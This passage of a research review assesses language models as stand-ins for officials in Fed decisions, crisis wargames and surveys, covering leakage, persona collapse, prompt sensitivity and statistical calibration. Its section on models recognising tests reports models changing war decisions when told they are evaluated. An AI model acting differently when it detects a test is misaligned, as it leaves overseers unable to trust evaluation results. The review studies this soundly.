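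*Modeling Hawkish-Dovish Latent Beliefs in Multi-Agent Debate-Based LLMs* (Takano, Hirano and Nakagawa, 2025) replaced named members with seven agents of five types, from "Strong Hawkish" to "Strong Dovish", with three of the seven neutral. Each agent received a Fed report on regional business conditions, recent inflation and unemployment figures, and the last two decisions. The agents then read one another's predictions and could change their own for up to ten rounds.

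The researchers chose 60 meetings between 2000 and 2025, leaving out long runs of identical decisions as too easy. The system got 31 right, one more than a rule that always predicts a hold. That comparison understates the system's performance a little, because the rule can never predict a change. On an F1 score that weights raises, holds and cuts equally, the system scored 0.476 and the rule would score 0.22. The debate improved the result, but by the paper's own counts the agents predicted a hold more often after it (296 times out of 420) than before it (234 times). This contradicts Takano and colleagues' conclusion that debate weakened the agents' bias toward holding.

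Helm and Dassori tested their twins on 32 meetings from 2022 to 2025. Before each one they gave the twins the current inflation, unemployment and interest rates, asked 30 questions about monetary policy, and averaged how hawkish the answers were. A simple classifier turned this average into a predicted decision. The twins had access to meeting transcripts only once the Fed had released them, about five years after each meeting. Accuracy was 69 per cent, but it would have been 75 per cent if the transcripts had been available from the meeting dates, because the twins would have drawn on documents that nobody outside the Fed had at the time.

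Two other papers report higher accuracy. In *FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025), simulated members studied the data, debated and voted, and the results matched 93.75 per cent of the actual decisions in 2023 and 2024. *FOMC In Silico* (Kazinnik and Sinclair, 2026) simulated 218 meetings from 2000 to June 2026 and classified 91 per cent of them correctly.

The table compares all five with two simple rules. Where a paper does not report a rule's score, the table uses one based on a count of the Fed's actual decisions. That count is approximate for the longest period.

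| Simulation | Meetings | Correct | Always hold | Repeat the last decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seok and colleagues | 8 (2018) | 75% | 50% | 0% |
| Takano and colleagues | 60 (chosen from 2000–2025) | 52% | 50% | Not reported |
| Hou and colleagues | 16 (2023–2024) | 94% | 56% | 75% |
| Helm and Dassori | 32 (2022–2025) | 69% | 47% | 78% |
| Kazinnik and Sinclair | 218 (2000–June 2026) | 91% | About 66% | About 80% |

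A rule that always predicts a repeat of the last decision would have been wrong at every meeting in 2018 and right at most meetings since 2022. A simulation can therefore look very good or very poor depending on which years its makers test it on and which rule they compare it with.

Kazinnik and Sinclair have the strongest result because it covers the most meetings and beats both rules by a clear margin. They also report similar accuracy before and after their model's training data ended, which counts against leakage as the explanation. Hou and colleagues beat the repeat rule by only three meetings. Helm and Dassori did worse than that rule, and on meetings after GPT-4o mini's training data ended, their index did no better than always predicting a hold.

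Their twins were also far better at sounding like the members than at voting like them. A classifier could barely tell the twins' statements from real ones. It scored 0.23, where 0 means it cannot tell them apart at all, and it scored 0.15 on two sets of a member's own statements. But when the researchers asked the twins directly for their votes, the resulting decisions were right at 17 of the 32 meetings, while always predicting a hold was right at 15. The twins' answers to the policy questions predicted the committee's decisions better than their votes did.

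The index did tend to turn hawkish or dovish about nine months before the interest rate reached the corresponding level, a longer lead than inflation figures alone gave. An investor might value that, but the index forecasts the general direction of policy and is little help in predicting what will happen at a given meeting or what a given member will do.

### Dissents, reversals and surprises

All the figures in the table are for the committee as a whole, so they do not measure how accurate any one member's twin was. Seok and colleagues did score named members, and found that the simulated members matched the real ones between 37.5 and 87.5 per cent of the time, excluding Janet Yellen, who voted only once that year. But the real members all voted the same way at every meeting, so the differences between the scores cannot reflect differences in how the officials voted. A model that did not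 simulate individual members would have matched every member perfectly if it had predicted the committee's decision at each meeting.

When officials nearly always agree, high accuracy for each of them is easy to achieve. Suppose 12 members vote at three meetings and one of them dissents once. Anyone who knows the committee's decisions can predict that everybody votes with the majority and be right about 35 of the 36 votes, or 97 per cent. A twin project that reported 95 per cent accuracy would be less accurate than this rule. The dissent is the only vote that can show whether the twins reproduce differences between members.

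Helm and Dassori's index was right 69 per cent of the time, whether it used all the twins or only the chair's. The differences between the twins did not help to predict the decision, which suggests that individual twins may add little. The reason could be that the chair leads the committee or that the members sound much alike.

Votes also hide disagreement. *Reading the Room with AI* (2026) uses language models to measure disagreement that doesn't show up in the votes of a committee that decides by consensus. A member who argues against a rate rise and then votes for it is recorded as a supporter. A twin that predicted opposition would be marked wrong, even though its prediction largely matched the member's view.

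Reversals are the other hard case. The committee changed course seven times in the period that Helm and Dassori tested, for example by holding after a series of rises. The repeat rule misses every reversal by design. The index predicted two of the seven, so it contained some information the rule lacked, but it missed all six rate cuts. Takano's system predicted 11 of 30 rises and cuts, and it never confused a rise with a cut. It also predicted a change at 10 of the 30 meetings where the committee held. False alarms have to count against a system, because one that always predicted a change would catch many of the actual changes.

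Investors already bet on the next decision in the federal funds futures market, so a simulation that agrees with the market gives them no new information. The test that matters to them is whether it can predict a decision the market does not expect. Helm and Dassori compared their index with seven alternatives, but not with the futures market.

George Washington University's *Faux Fed, Real Stakes* describes a simulation that Sinclair ran hours before the Fed's meeting in July 2025. Both the simulated and the real committee left interest rates unchanged. Both also had dissenting members, with two governors voting for a cut at the real meeting. The dissent is a more impressive match than the hold, which most people expected. However, the researchers had told the simulated members to reflect the political pressure for lower rates, and this may have been enough to make some of them dissent.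 The match would be much stronger evidence if the same two governors had dissented in the simulation.

### A president in a crisis

The Fed is close to the best case for predicting officials. Its members face the same question every few weeks, choose from three options, and leave a long public record. Surprises upset financial markets, so members also use their speeches partly to prepare listeners for their decisions.

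A head of state in a military crisis has little reason to reveal their plans. A president may threaten a war that nobody in the government wants, or promise restraint while preparing an attack. A twin built from such speeches would learn the threats and promises, but nothing in the speeches would show which ones the president meant. The records that could help, such as minutes of private meetings, often stay secret for decades. Even the Fed releases its transcripts only after about five years, too late to show what a new member says in private.

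There are also very few comparable decisions. A leader might face three serious military crises in a career, each against a different opponent. Even if a twin correctly predicted whether the leader would use force in all three, coin flips would do the same one time in eight. The Congress method does not help, because it relies on colleagues who have already voted on the same bill, and no other president has faced the same crisis.

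Past crises are also poor tests because the model's training data probably includes how they ended. If a twin of John F. Kennedy chooses a naval blockade of Cuba, its answer doesn't show whether it reproduced his reasoning or recalled his decision. *Benchmarking LLMs for Political Science* (2025) had GPT-4o vote on behalf of countries at the United Nations. Its balanced accuracy, which gives each kind of vote equal weight so that always voting yes scores poorly, was 0.675 for votes from the period covered by its training data and 0.528 for later ones. The later votes may have been harder to predict for other reasons, but a drop of this size would be expected if the model had partly memorized the earlier results.

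A fair test must use decisions the leader makes after the model's training has ended. No published study appears to have built a language-model twin of a named head of state, recorded its predictions, and compared them with what that leader later did. The closest evidence comes from twins of legislators and central bankers, who make decisions more often and more publicly. Even for these officials, simple rules such as "votes with the party" or "same as last time" sometimes predicted decisions better than the twins did.

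## Why do models diverge from people, and can it be repaired?

Models that play judges, central bankers and security advisers often sound like real officials but make different decisions. This has several causes, and fixing one can make another worse. For example, a longer persona prompt may make one simulated minister more recognisable but make the members of a simulated cabinet more alike.

### A population in one corner of the map

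The best recent measurement of how alike simulated people are to one another comes from ordinary politics. In *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026) used data from 3,268 adults in Chile, France and Brazil who had chosen between pairs of policy proposals. They gave models from three families the same pairs and each person's background, and had the models choose as that person. They then mapped the choices so that people who chose alike sat close together. In the main comparisons, the variance in simulated people's positions on the map was 0.4 to 10.5 per cent of the variance in real people's positions. If real people typically sat 10 units from the middle of the map, simulated people would sit 0.6 to 3.2 units from it.

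The models were also poor at predicting individuals. When predicting each Chilean's last two choices, they were right 53 to 61 per cent of the time, while a rule that always picked the more popular proposal was right 68 per cent of the time.

One reason for the low dispersion is that the same model writes every answer. Another is the way developers train models after the models have learned from text. They reward answers that people rate highly and penalise the model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, cite a formula for the ideal result of this procedure. If π₀ is the probability of an answer before the training and r is the score that the answer earns, the new probability π follows

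π ∝ π₀ × exp(r / β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model would at first strike 30 times in 100, like the invented officials who faced no deadline. If holding fire earns one point more than striking and β is 1, strikes fall to about 14 in 100. If β is 0.5, they fall to between 5 and 6. The raters need not want uniform answers for this to happen, since a modest preference for one answer is enough.

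Raising the temperature, the setting that controls how much chance enters a model's answers, does little to restore human variation. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia tried three temperatures with nine models on the Chilean data, and the variance in the models' answers never exceeded 6.2 per cent of the variance in people's answers. Randomness makes answers noisier, but it doesn't reproduce the differences between real conservatives' and socialists' answers.

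Adding more personas does not help much either. *The Chameleon's Limit* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models a personality test under 1,144 personas, each with 26 traits such as age, occupation and political leaning. Depending on the model, between 6 and 80 per cent of real test-takers gave answers similar to those of at least one simulated person, and this share grew only slowly as the number of personas rose from 50 to 1,100. The paper calls this result persona collapse. The personas were random combinations of traits, so they may have described different kinds of people from the test-takers, which could explain part of the gap. But when one of the models, Qwen3-32B, played 2,058 real people, its answers also fell into separate clumps, while the people's own answers were spread evenly.

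The models that followed their personas most faithfully exaggerated them instead. Their simulated people with high and low levels of a trait differed by more than six standard deviations, while psychologists already call a difference of two "huge". If a prompt describes a general as bold, such a model may give the general no other traits. Simulated groups can therefore be both too uniform and too extreme, with a few sharply separated types and nobody in between.

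Adding detail to personas can make models diverge further from people. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) reports that each added attribute moved the personas closer together in the models' internal representations. Simple personas also predicted responses to advertisements, emails and social media posts better than detailed ones that experts had designed.

A more promising repair is to drop the characters and ask the model once what share of a population would choose each option. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) compared this with having the model play many characters who each make one choice. The characters' answers collapsed in 85 per cent of cases, most severely when one option looked like the only rational one. The model evidently has information about variety that its characters' answers don't reflect, though its estimates of the shares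 may still be wrong. An analyst could use such estimates to judge how often cabinets would order a blockade, but they can't replace the players in a wargame, who have to make moves.

### Before and after a model becomes an assistant

Models' odd choices could come from the text they learn from or from later training, which researchers call post-training. The cleanest way to separate the two is to compare a base model, which has only learned to continue text, with the assistant a developer makes from it. Both have learned from the same text, so any difference between them must come from post-training.

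*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) compares base models with their post-trained versions, using transcripts collected from psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. It measures how much probability each model gave to what the person actually did. The base model did better in almost every direct comparison. The average drop was 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for those trained to reason step by step. Both are below 0.2, which psychologists usually call a small effect. But the drop has grown with each generation of Alibaba's Qwen models, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the base models kept improving.

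Greater certainty alone cannot explain the loss, because it would not have changed how often the models' top answers matched people's answers, and post-training made those matches less frequent. The loss was largest in reasoning and language tasks. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models pick up human shortcuts and mistakes from text, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them. That would fit the experiments with judges, in which the strongest models followed the law far more strictly than the judges did.

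Shapira and colleagues found a much larger effect in games where two players interact over several rounds. They tested 120 pairs of base and post-trained models on 10,050 decisions by people who had bargained over money, negotiated a price, judged a seller's honesty, or chosen whether to cooperate. Most of these people did not know that their opponents were language models. The base model predicted the human choices better than its post-trained counterpart in 213 of 235 comparisons. Prompts that told the models to play someone selfish or emotional, or to predict what a human would do, barely changed this result.

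The pattern reversed when there was no history between the players:

| Setting | Base model better | Post-trained model better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining, first round | 32 | 61 |
| Bargaining, later rounds | 82 | 4 |
| Price negotiation, first round | 33 | 39 |
| Price negotiation, later rounds | 56 | 1 |
| One-round games | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

People facing a new game often choose roughly what a textbook would advise. Once someone has cheated or insulted them, they retaliate, bluff and hold grudges, and raters don't reward models for behaving that way. This may be one reason the models in Solopova's crisis exercises matched the students better in the first round than in the second, although that comparison had other weaknesses. The weaker match in the second round is a problem for crisis simulation, where what happens after the first exchange matters most.

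The two projects disagree about simple choices. Binz and colleagues found that base models did better in every domain they examined. The difference may come from the prompts, since their transcripts include a participant's earlier responses, while the other project presented its lotteries without any history.

Safety training may also affect models' choices. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne suggests that OpenAI's training gave GPT-5.2 a high threshold for escalation, which a deadline could overcome. In both games where GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war, it had ordered a more limited campaign, which the game's accident rule then escalated. Payne concedes that nobody outside OpenAI can prove the cause. In the nearest comparison, a game run by Rivera and colleagues, GPT-4 used nuclear weapons far more often without safety training than with it. Post-training therefore changed the model's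 choices, but the game had no human players, so it cannot show which version was closer to people.

Researchers could use base models as stand-ins, but these are awkward to work with. When Shapira and colleagues replaced a rigid answer format with looser wording, the probability that base models gave to valid answers fell from about 90 per cent to below 10 per cent. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic also don't release base versions of their leading models. For now, base models are better suited to choosing from a short list of actions than to simulating a committee debate.

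### Same crisis, different words

A stand-in should give similar advice when someone describes the same crisis in different words. Shrivastava and colleagues tested this in 2024 with five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wrote free-form advice to the US president in a version of the Taiwan Strait game. The researchers scored how far two answers differed in meaning, from 0 for identical texts to about 1 for unrelated ones. For comparison, replacing words in a text with synonyms scored 0.08, and changing its meaning scored 0.37. Two of GPT-4's answers to the same prompt scored 0.73. In one, GPT-4 advised withdrawing the damaged destroyer for repairs, and in the other it advised spending $200 million on automated defences and letting crews use non-lethal force.

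With random sampling turned off, rewording prompts without changing their meaning produced about as much inconsistency as a temperature of 0.2, and much less than the usual setting of 1. Changing the crisis, the model's role or the country it advised had a larger effect than rewording. The paper's abstract overstates these results by making rewording sound like a bigger problem than chance.

Newer models still often give different answers when asked the same question again. In their 2026 nuclear benchmark, Jensen and colleagues asked each of eight models every question five times. A model's five answers all matched on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, with rates ranging from 25 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 24 per cent of the escalation questions, a model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. No officials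 answered the same questions, so nobody knows whether five officials would agree with each other more often, or whether one official asked on five different days would be more consistent.

The options on the menu also affect what models choose. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), an earlier benchmark by the same group, put 400 scenarios to seven models from 2024. When the menu offered a middle course between staying out and intervening heavily, every model chose heavy intervention less often. In the newer benchmark, the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of questions. On arms control, where the original menu had offered only yes or no, models chose the new option in 14 of 24 answers and each time proposed to cooperate on conditions. A diplomat would probably have wanted the same third option, so some of the apparent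 difference between models and officials may come from menus that suit neither.

Replacing one model with another can change the results more than rewording the prompt does. In the 2025 benchmark, the small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 chose to use force 26 percentage points more often than the large version. A model's behavior on one kind of question is also a poor guide to its behavior on another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the least forceful models in the 2026 crisis scenarios, yet it refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models.

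Differences between countries are just as unstable. In 2025, when the choice was between force and no force, three of the seven models advised the United States and Britain to use force more than half the time, and none did so for China, Russia or India. A year later, the United States received the fewest nuclear recommendations of any nuclear-armed state. Both the models and the questions had changed, so it is unclear which caused the difference. Still, a correction for excessive American use of force, based on the first results, would have made the second set of answers worse.

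Small details of a prompt can reverse a political pattern. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia told Qwen3-32B where each person stood on a numbered left–right scale. In Chile, the model's division of the proposals between left and right had a correlation of about −0.44 with the human pattern. When the prompt labelled the ends of the scale as extreme left and extreme right, the correlation rose to 0.41. But agreement with individual Chileans rose by only about 4 percentage points, and the simulated people became even more alike. In all three countries, swapping the order of the two proposals changed between 12 and 31 per cent of the models' choices.

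Some of the divergence is easy to repair. Researchers can use a single model version, shuffle the answer options, write several versions of each prompt and average over many runs. These steps make the result reproducible. Averaging also removes errors that vary between runs and wordings, but it doesn't remove a bias that appears in all of them.

Prompts and sampling settings can also make a model escalate less. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) repeated the design of Rivera and colleagues with a small Mistral model. A temperature near zero cut the escalation score on the last day by 40 per cent, and a prompt to consider de-escalation cut it by 42 per cent. These changes make the model a better stand-in only if the people it represents would escalate as little, and the study had no human players for comparison.

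### Ten strikes to none

A small informal test suggests that a model can favour one side whichever role it plays, which would make it useless as a stand-in in a two-sided game. Fitoussi (2026), in *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 lead a country whose enemy is about to kill 1,000 of its civilians. The only way to stop the attack is to destroy a missile battery, which would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude struck in 10 of 12 runs as the United States facing China, but in none of 12 as China facing the United States, with the text otherwise identical. It struck in all 12 runs as Israel facing Iran and in none as Iran facing Israel.

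Claude's explanations didn't mention the enemy's identity. When it played the United States, it called the strike proportionate because the number of deaths would be equal, but when it played China, it cited the equal numbers as a reason the strike was hard to justify.

Chance would produce a split of ten to none less than once in 10,000 tries, so the country names almost certainly mattered in this prompt. But all 24 runs used one story in one wording, and more runs of that story would not show what happens in others. Even for this story, no strikes in 12 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 26 per cent. By Fitoussi's account, the larger Claude Opus 5.5 did not show the pattern and the smaller Haiku 5.5 showed a weaker form of it, so the result does not apply to Claude models in general. The test also had no human players, and real leaders might treat the two sides differently too,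 for example because they expect different reprisals.

Any two-sided simulation can easily include the same check by swapping the names and running it again. Removing the names would be a poor repair. Although it would stop the model from favouring Washington, it would also stop it from using what it has learned about how Chinese leaders decide.

### Answers the model has seen before

Leakage makes models look more like people than they are, whether they recall a famous experiment or the end of the Cuban missile crisis.

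The simplest way to detect leakage is to give the model the start of a test item and see whether it supplies the rest. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) uses a well-known arithmetic question about the ages of Jerica and Louis. If a model is given only "Jerica is" and continues with "twice Louis' age", it has very likely memorised the question. This test works when the wording is distinctive, but it can miss cases where a model has learned a fact, such as Kennedy's choice of a blockade, without memorising any particular sentence about it.

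In another check, *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) gave a model the reference and main claim of a published paper, without the data, and asked how large the effect was. The researchers flagged a paper as possibly contaminated if the answer came within 0.05 standard deviations of the published figure. Many effects in psychology are of similar size, so some guesses would also come that close by chance. The researchers report that their results were largely robust to this check.

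Researchers can also reword the questions. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), new wording lowered six models' scores on a standard exam benchmark by 7.0 percentage points on average, and by 19.8 points in law and in ethics. Memorization probably explains part of the drop, but rewording can also change models' answers to questions that weren't in their training data. A fairer test would reword both old and new questions and check whether scores fall more on the old ones.

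To test whether a model is repeating history when it simulates a past crisis, changing a decisive fact works better than rewording the scenario. A researcher could rewrite the Cuban missile crisis so that the missiles are already operational, or so that the navy cannot enforce a blockade. If the model, playing the president, still orders a blockade, it is probably repeating the historical decision.

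No prompt can remove what a model has learned, so the safest repair is to use a new scenario. But researchers then need new human players to compare with the model.

### When the model knows it is a test

A model can also recognise a test it has never seen. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) gave six models the instructions from 576 studies, and the models correctly identified the study's aim in 65.2 per cent of cases. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, a model released in November 2026, found more signs that the model recognised when it was being evaluated.

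The 65.2 per cent measures only whether models could guess a study's purpose, not whether they acted on the guess. But Chupilkin's experiment shows that awareness of a test can affect their decisions. Models became much less willing to start a war when told in one sentence that they were being tested for alignment with human values. People also change their behaviour when they work out what an experimenter wants, but models may change theirs in a different direction because developers train them with safety tests in mind.

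How much this matters depends on the use. A model that plays a role in a wargame faces an invented crisis both in researchers' tests and in planners' use, so there is little reason to expect its behaviour to change. The danger is greater when a model moves from tests to live work, such as reading real intelligence reports during a crisis. The best available check is to run the same scenario with and without the signs of a test, such as tidy answer menus and invented country names. If the model's choices change, a good test score is weak evidence of how it will behave in live work.

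### Which repairs carry over to new tasks?

Most repairs start with the prompt. Binz and colleagues gave models each participant's age, gender, nationality and education, plus questionnaire results when available. This barely changed the models' predictions of individual responses, by between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations. It didn't help even in experiments on children's development, where age matters. Detailed records about a person can help when they cover the same topic as the question. The interviews of Park and colleagues helped models predict survey answers but not choices in economic games.

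Examples of a person's earlier choices are more useful than a description of the person. Liu and Ding found that, on some tasks, the Centaur model could predict a person's next choice well from the earlier ones alone. But those choices all came from the same person doing the same task, so the finding is evidence that a record of interest-rate votes can help predict the next vote, not that it would predict a decision about war.

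Fine-tuning changes the model itself, and its effect depends heavily on the training data. Xiao and colleagues examined models that developers had fine-tuned to play characters. After a small Llama model was trained on literary characters, the share of real people with a simulated neighbour fell from 47 to 16 per cent. For a larger Qwen model, the share fell from 64 to 38 per cent after two rounds of such training. Training on novels teaches a model to play vivid types, which is nearly the opposite of what simulating a realistic population requires.

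In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz and colleagues instead trained a model, Centaur, on real people's choices. They froze Llama's existing parameters and added new ones equal to 0.15 per cent of the total. They trained these to predict only the participant's responses in each transcript, not the instructions. Training took about five days on one graphics processor.

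The results on unfamiliar tasks are the best evidence for any of these repairs. The table converts the paper's scores into the probability each model typically gave to the choice a person made.

| Task outside the training data | Centaur | Original Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar game with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Game with three options, after training on two or on more than three | 66% | 54% | 38% |
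| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | None available |

In 2026 Binz and colleagues retested Centaur on experiments from their larger collection that it had not been trained on. Its match to human behavior improved by an average of 0.28 standard deviations, give or take about 0.2. This gain is roughly twice the loss that ordinary post-training causes, so post-training need not make a model less like people. The same lead author built Centaur and ran both evaluations, so independent tests on new tasks would be especially valuable.

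Centaur also reproduced some of the variation among people that other models lose. In a game where some people plan ahead and others repeat whatever was rewarded last time, its simulated players included planners, repeaters and mixtures of the two, much as the human group did. However, Centaur had been trained on a version of that game. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that Centaur has no explicit mechanism for evaluating first moves by planning ahead, so the similar variation does not show that it plans as people do.

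Liu and Ding don't reject Centaur's general approach, despite the shortcuts they found. They recommend testing such models on unusual cases, and a new crisis would be one.

Fine-tuning on human choices has improved predictions on unseen tasks. Richer personas have not reliably improved predictions, and changes to the prompt have mostly made answers steadier or calmer. But the unseen tasks were still laboratory tasks, such as games, puzzles and moral dilemmas, and most participants were ordinary volunteers. Building a model like Centaur for crises would require records of how officials choose in crises. Centaur learned from more than 10 million choices, while the 48 expert teams in the Taiwan Strait game, with 21 possible actions each, produced about a thousand yes-or-no decisions.

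## How can a stand-in be validated when officials are few?

Recorded decisions by officials are scarce, which makes it hard to test a model of them as well as to train one. A researcher who studies deputy foreign ministers may be able to recruit only ten of them for one afternoon.

Researchers can test a model where human answers are plentiful and then rely on it where there are few. Alternatively, they can collect a few answers from officials and use them to correct the model, a method called statistical calibration. Hullman and colleagues compare the two approaches in their February 2026 review. They conclude that a match on one task does not guarantee against bias on another, but that statistical calibration does provide a guarantee if certain assumptions hold.

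### Trusting a model beyond its test

Their argument rests on econometric work by Ludwig and others, which sets two conditions for simply using a model's answers in place of people's. First, there must be no leakage, meaning the scenarios must not appear in the model's training data. Second, the model's errors must not change the quantity being estimated. For example, if a user wants to know the effect of a deadline, the model must not overstate officials' willingness to strike by more when there is a deadline than when there is none.

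A model can meet the second condition on one task and fail it on the next, because its errors may be related to a feature found only in the new scenario. The only sure check is to collect human answers to the new task, but a researcher with enough of those would have little need for the model. Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 studies, only one of which compared models with people on novel scenarios.

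This shows only that nobody has ruled out bias on a new task, not that a model will be biased. Defenders can fairly reply that calibration is often impossible for the people they most want to study. Hullman and colleagues report that some advocates hope to use models for elites, small minorities, people from the past, and questionnaires too long for anyone to finish. A foreign cabinet will not supply the human answers that calibration needs, and the country expert whom a model would replace may be biased too.

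Some defenders of stand-ins argue for only partial trust in them. *AI Behavioral Science* (2025), a research agenda by economists, computer scientists and others, calls for separate validation of each use of a model, such as simulating people or predicting what they will do. *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations* (2025) simulates members of societies outside the rich Western countries where most experiments take place. It recommends the method for preliminary work and for generating hypotheses about people who are hard to reach.

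Practitioners seem willing to trust a simulation beyond the cases they have checked. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025) followed policymakers who used simulated crowds to prepare for emergencies. After checking the simulation on mundane scenarios, they came to trust it on novel ones. This finding shows how trust grows, which can happen even when a simulation is inaccurate. The simulation was also useful when it looked wrong, because policymakers explained why and, in the process, stated knowledge they had never written down.

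A model that matches human decisions on related tasks may be good enough for choosing which scenarios to try on the few officials available. But that match is a poor basis for telling a minister that a deadline raises the chance of a strike by 20 percentage points.

Hullman and colleagues credit Manning and Horton with a partial way around the problem. The researcher lists every version of a scenario in advance, for example by combining four deadlines, five adversaries and ten kinds of incident into 200 versions. People answer a random selection of these. Because the selection is random, the model's accuracy on it is a fair estimate of its accuracy on the whole list, even if the model has memorised some of the versions. The estimate applies only to the listed versions, not to crises in general, and only to the kind of people who answered.

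### How the correction works

Calibration starts with shared cases, which are cases that have both a human answer and a model answer. The model also answers for many more cases that no person has answered. The basic correction is

calibrated estimate = model estimate on all cases + (human estimate − model estimate on the shared cases)

Suppose a model puts the effect of a deadline at 0.30, or 30 percentage points, across all the officials it simulates. On the shared cases, the human effect is 0.12 and the model's is 0.28. The model overshoots by 0.16 where researchers can check it, so they subtract 0.16 from its overall estimate:

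0.30 + (0.12 − 0.28) = 0.14

The same sum in a different order shows what the model contributes:

0.12 + (0.30 − 0.28) = 0.14

The model raises the human estimate by only 0.02, from 0.12 to 0.14. That 0.02 is the difference the model predicts between the officials who answered and all the others. If the model overstated every official's reaction by another 0.50, both of its figures would rise by 0.50 and the result would still be 0.14. The correction removes a constant error, but it also discards whatever the model got right about the average effect.

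Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *No Free Lunch* that survey statisticians have long used this formula under the name "difference estimator". Its recent revival is called prediction-powered inference.

The most important assumption is that the shared cases represent the target group. Ideally, the researcher draws respondents at random from that group. If some kinds of people were more likely to respond, the researcher has to know by how much and reweight them. Suppose instead that the shared cases are retired officials, and that the true effect among serving officials is 0.05 while the model estimates 0.30. The model's error is then 0.25 for serving officials but 0.16 for retired ones. Calibration subtracts only 0.16, so the estimate is still 0.14, nearly three times the true effect, and the researcher can't detect the problem from the data.

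Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, faced this problem when they applied a correction learned from one sample of American partisans to another. Because the second sample had no human answers to the same questions, they did not claim the corrected figures were accurate and reported only how close the figures came to the first sample's results.

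The other assumptions are easier to meet. Nobody may train or tune the model on the shared answers, because its errors on those cases would then be smaller than its errors elsewhere. The model, prompt and settings must be the same for every case. There must also be enough shared cases to estimate the error, which is difficult when few officials are available. The method treats the human answers as the truth, so calibrating against officials who are playing a game gives an estimate of how officials play games. It doesn't show whether they would make the same decisions in a real crisis.

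### Why the model added so little

Zhu and colleagues tested calibration on the three foreign-policy biases that they had simulated with GPT-4o. They estimated each bias using only a random subset of the human results, then measured how far that estimate was from the one based on all the results. They repeated this many times with different subsets. The table gives the mean error for people who decided alone, averaged over the three tasks.

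| Share of human results used | Human data alone | Weighted correction | Full correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.151 | 0.150 | 0.184 |
| 25% | 0.086 | 0.085 | 0.100 |
| 50% | 0.049 | 0.048 | 0.060 |
| 75% | 0.028 | 0.028 | 0.035 |

The full correction is the formula above. The weighted correction multiplies the model's adjustment by a number, λ, which the researchers estimate from the shared cases. In the invented example, the adjustment is 0.02, so a λ of 0.12 would raise the estimate from 0.12 to about 0.122. Zhu and colleagues' median weights were 0.11 to 0.12, which means the procedure typically discarded nearly nine-tenths of the model's adjustment. The results were barely distinguishable from those obtained without a model. Using the whole adjustment made the estimates worse than those from human data alone.

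Calibration helps only if the model can predict which people will answer above or below the average for the version they read, which is a different skill from the one that makes a simulation look good. Wang and colleagues measure this skill with the correlation ρ between human and model answers among people who saw the same version. With unlimited extra model answers and the best weight, the variance of the estimate falls by at most a fraction ρ². If GPT-4o's answers varied about as much as people's, a weight of 0.12 would imply a correlation of about 0.12. That would cut the variance by 1.4 per cent and the typical error by 0.7 per cent, from 0.086 to a little over 0.085.

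Wang and colleagues found even weaker correlations, with a median of 0.028, in 12 behavioural experiments with the digital twins that Toubia's group built from 500 survey answers per person. In an experiment on framing, the twins' effect was fairly close in size to the human one (0.94 standard deviations against 0.76), but the correlation was 0.003. The highest correlation, 0.26, came from a task in which the twins got the direction of the effect wrong. A model can therefore be right about the average but useless for calibration, or the reverse.

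Those twins ran on GPT-4.1-mini, and newer models do only slightly better. On questions about how Democrats and Republicans see each other, where knowing a person's party should help a lot, the average correlation was 0.22 for GPT-5.4 and 0.19 for GPT-4.1-mini. The largest reduction in variance for any of the six models was 6.9 per cent.

Larger human samples have not produced much bigger gains. Hullman and colleagues describe a project that added 100,000 model answers to 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas. The combined data gave a result as precise as 11,275 human decisions would have given.

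Any sample of officials is likely to be lopsided. Zhu and colleagues also tested the model's adjustment on lopsided human samples, such as those with too many conservatives, men or educated people. The adjustment brought the estimate closer to the full human result in 40.7 per cent of 120,000 draws and took it further away in most of the others. On average, the estimate was more accurate without the adjustment. They suggest that the biases may not have differed much between kinds of people, which would leave little for the model to correct.

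### A pilot, two vaccines trials and a village

The few available answers could instead be used to fine-tune a model. Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, using two field trials aimed at raising COVID-19 vaccination, one in Sweden and one in rural Ghana. They fine-tuned four open models on the pilot, a fifth of each trial, and used them to predict the outcome for people who were not in the training data.

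The tuned models matched most vaccination rates to within sampling error, but they reproduced the pilot's results, including those due to chance. In Sweden, a cash payment had raised vaccination by 1.6 points in the pilot and by 4.7 points among the people held out for testing. The models tuned on the pilot predicted increases of 1.6 to 2.8 points. In 72 comparisons with ordinary regressions fitted to the same data, a tuned model was more accurate once and less accurate 26 times, with no clear difference in the other 45. A model tuned on twenty officials would probably repeat the answers those twenty happened to give.

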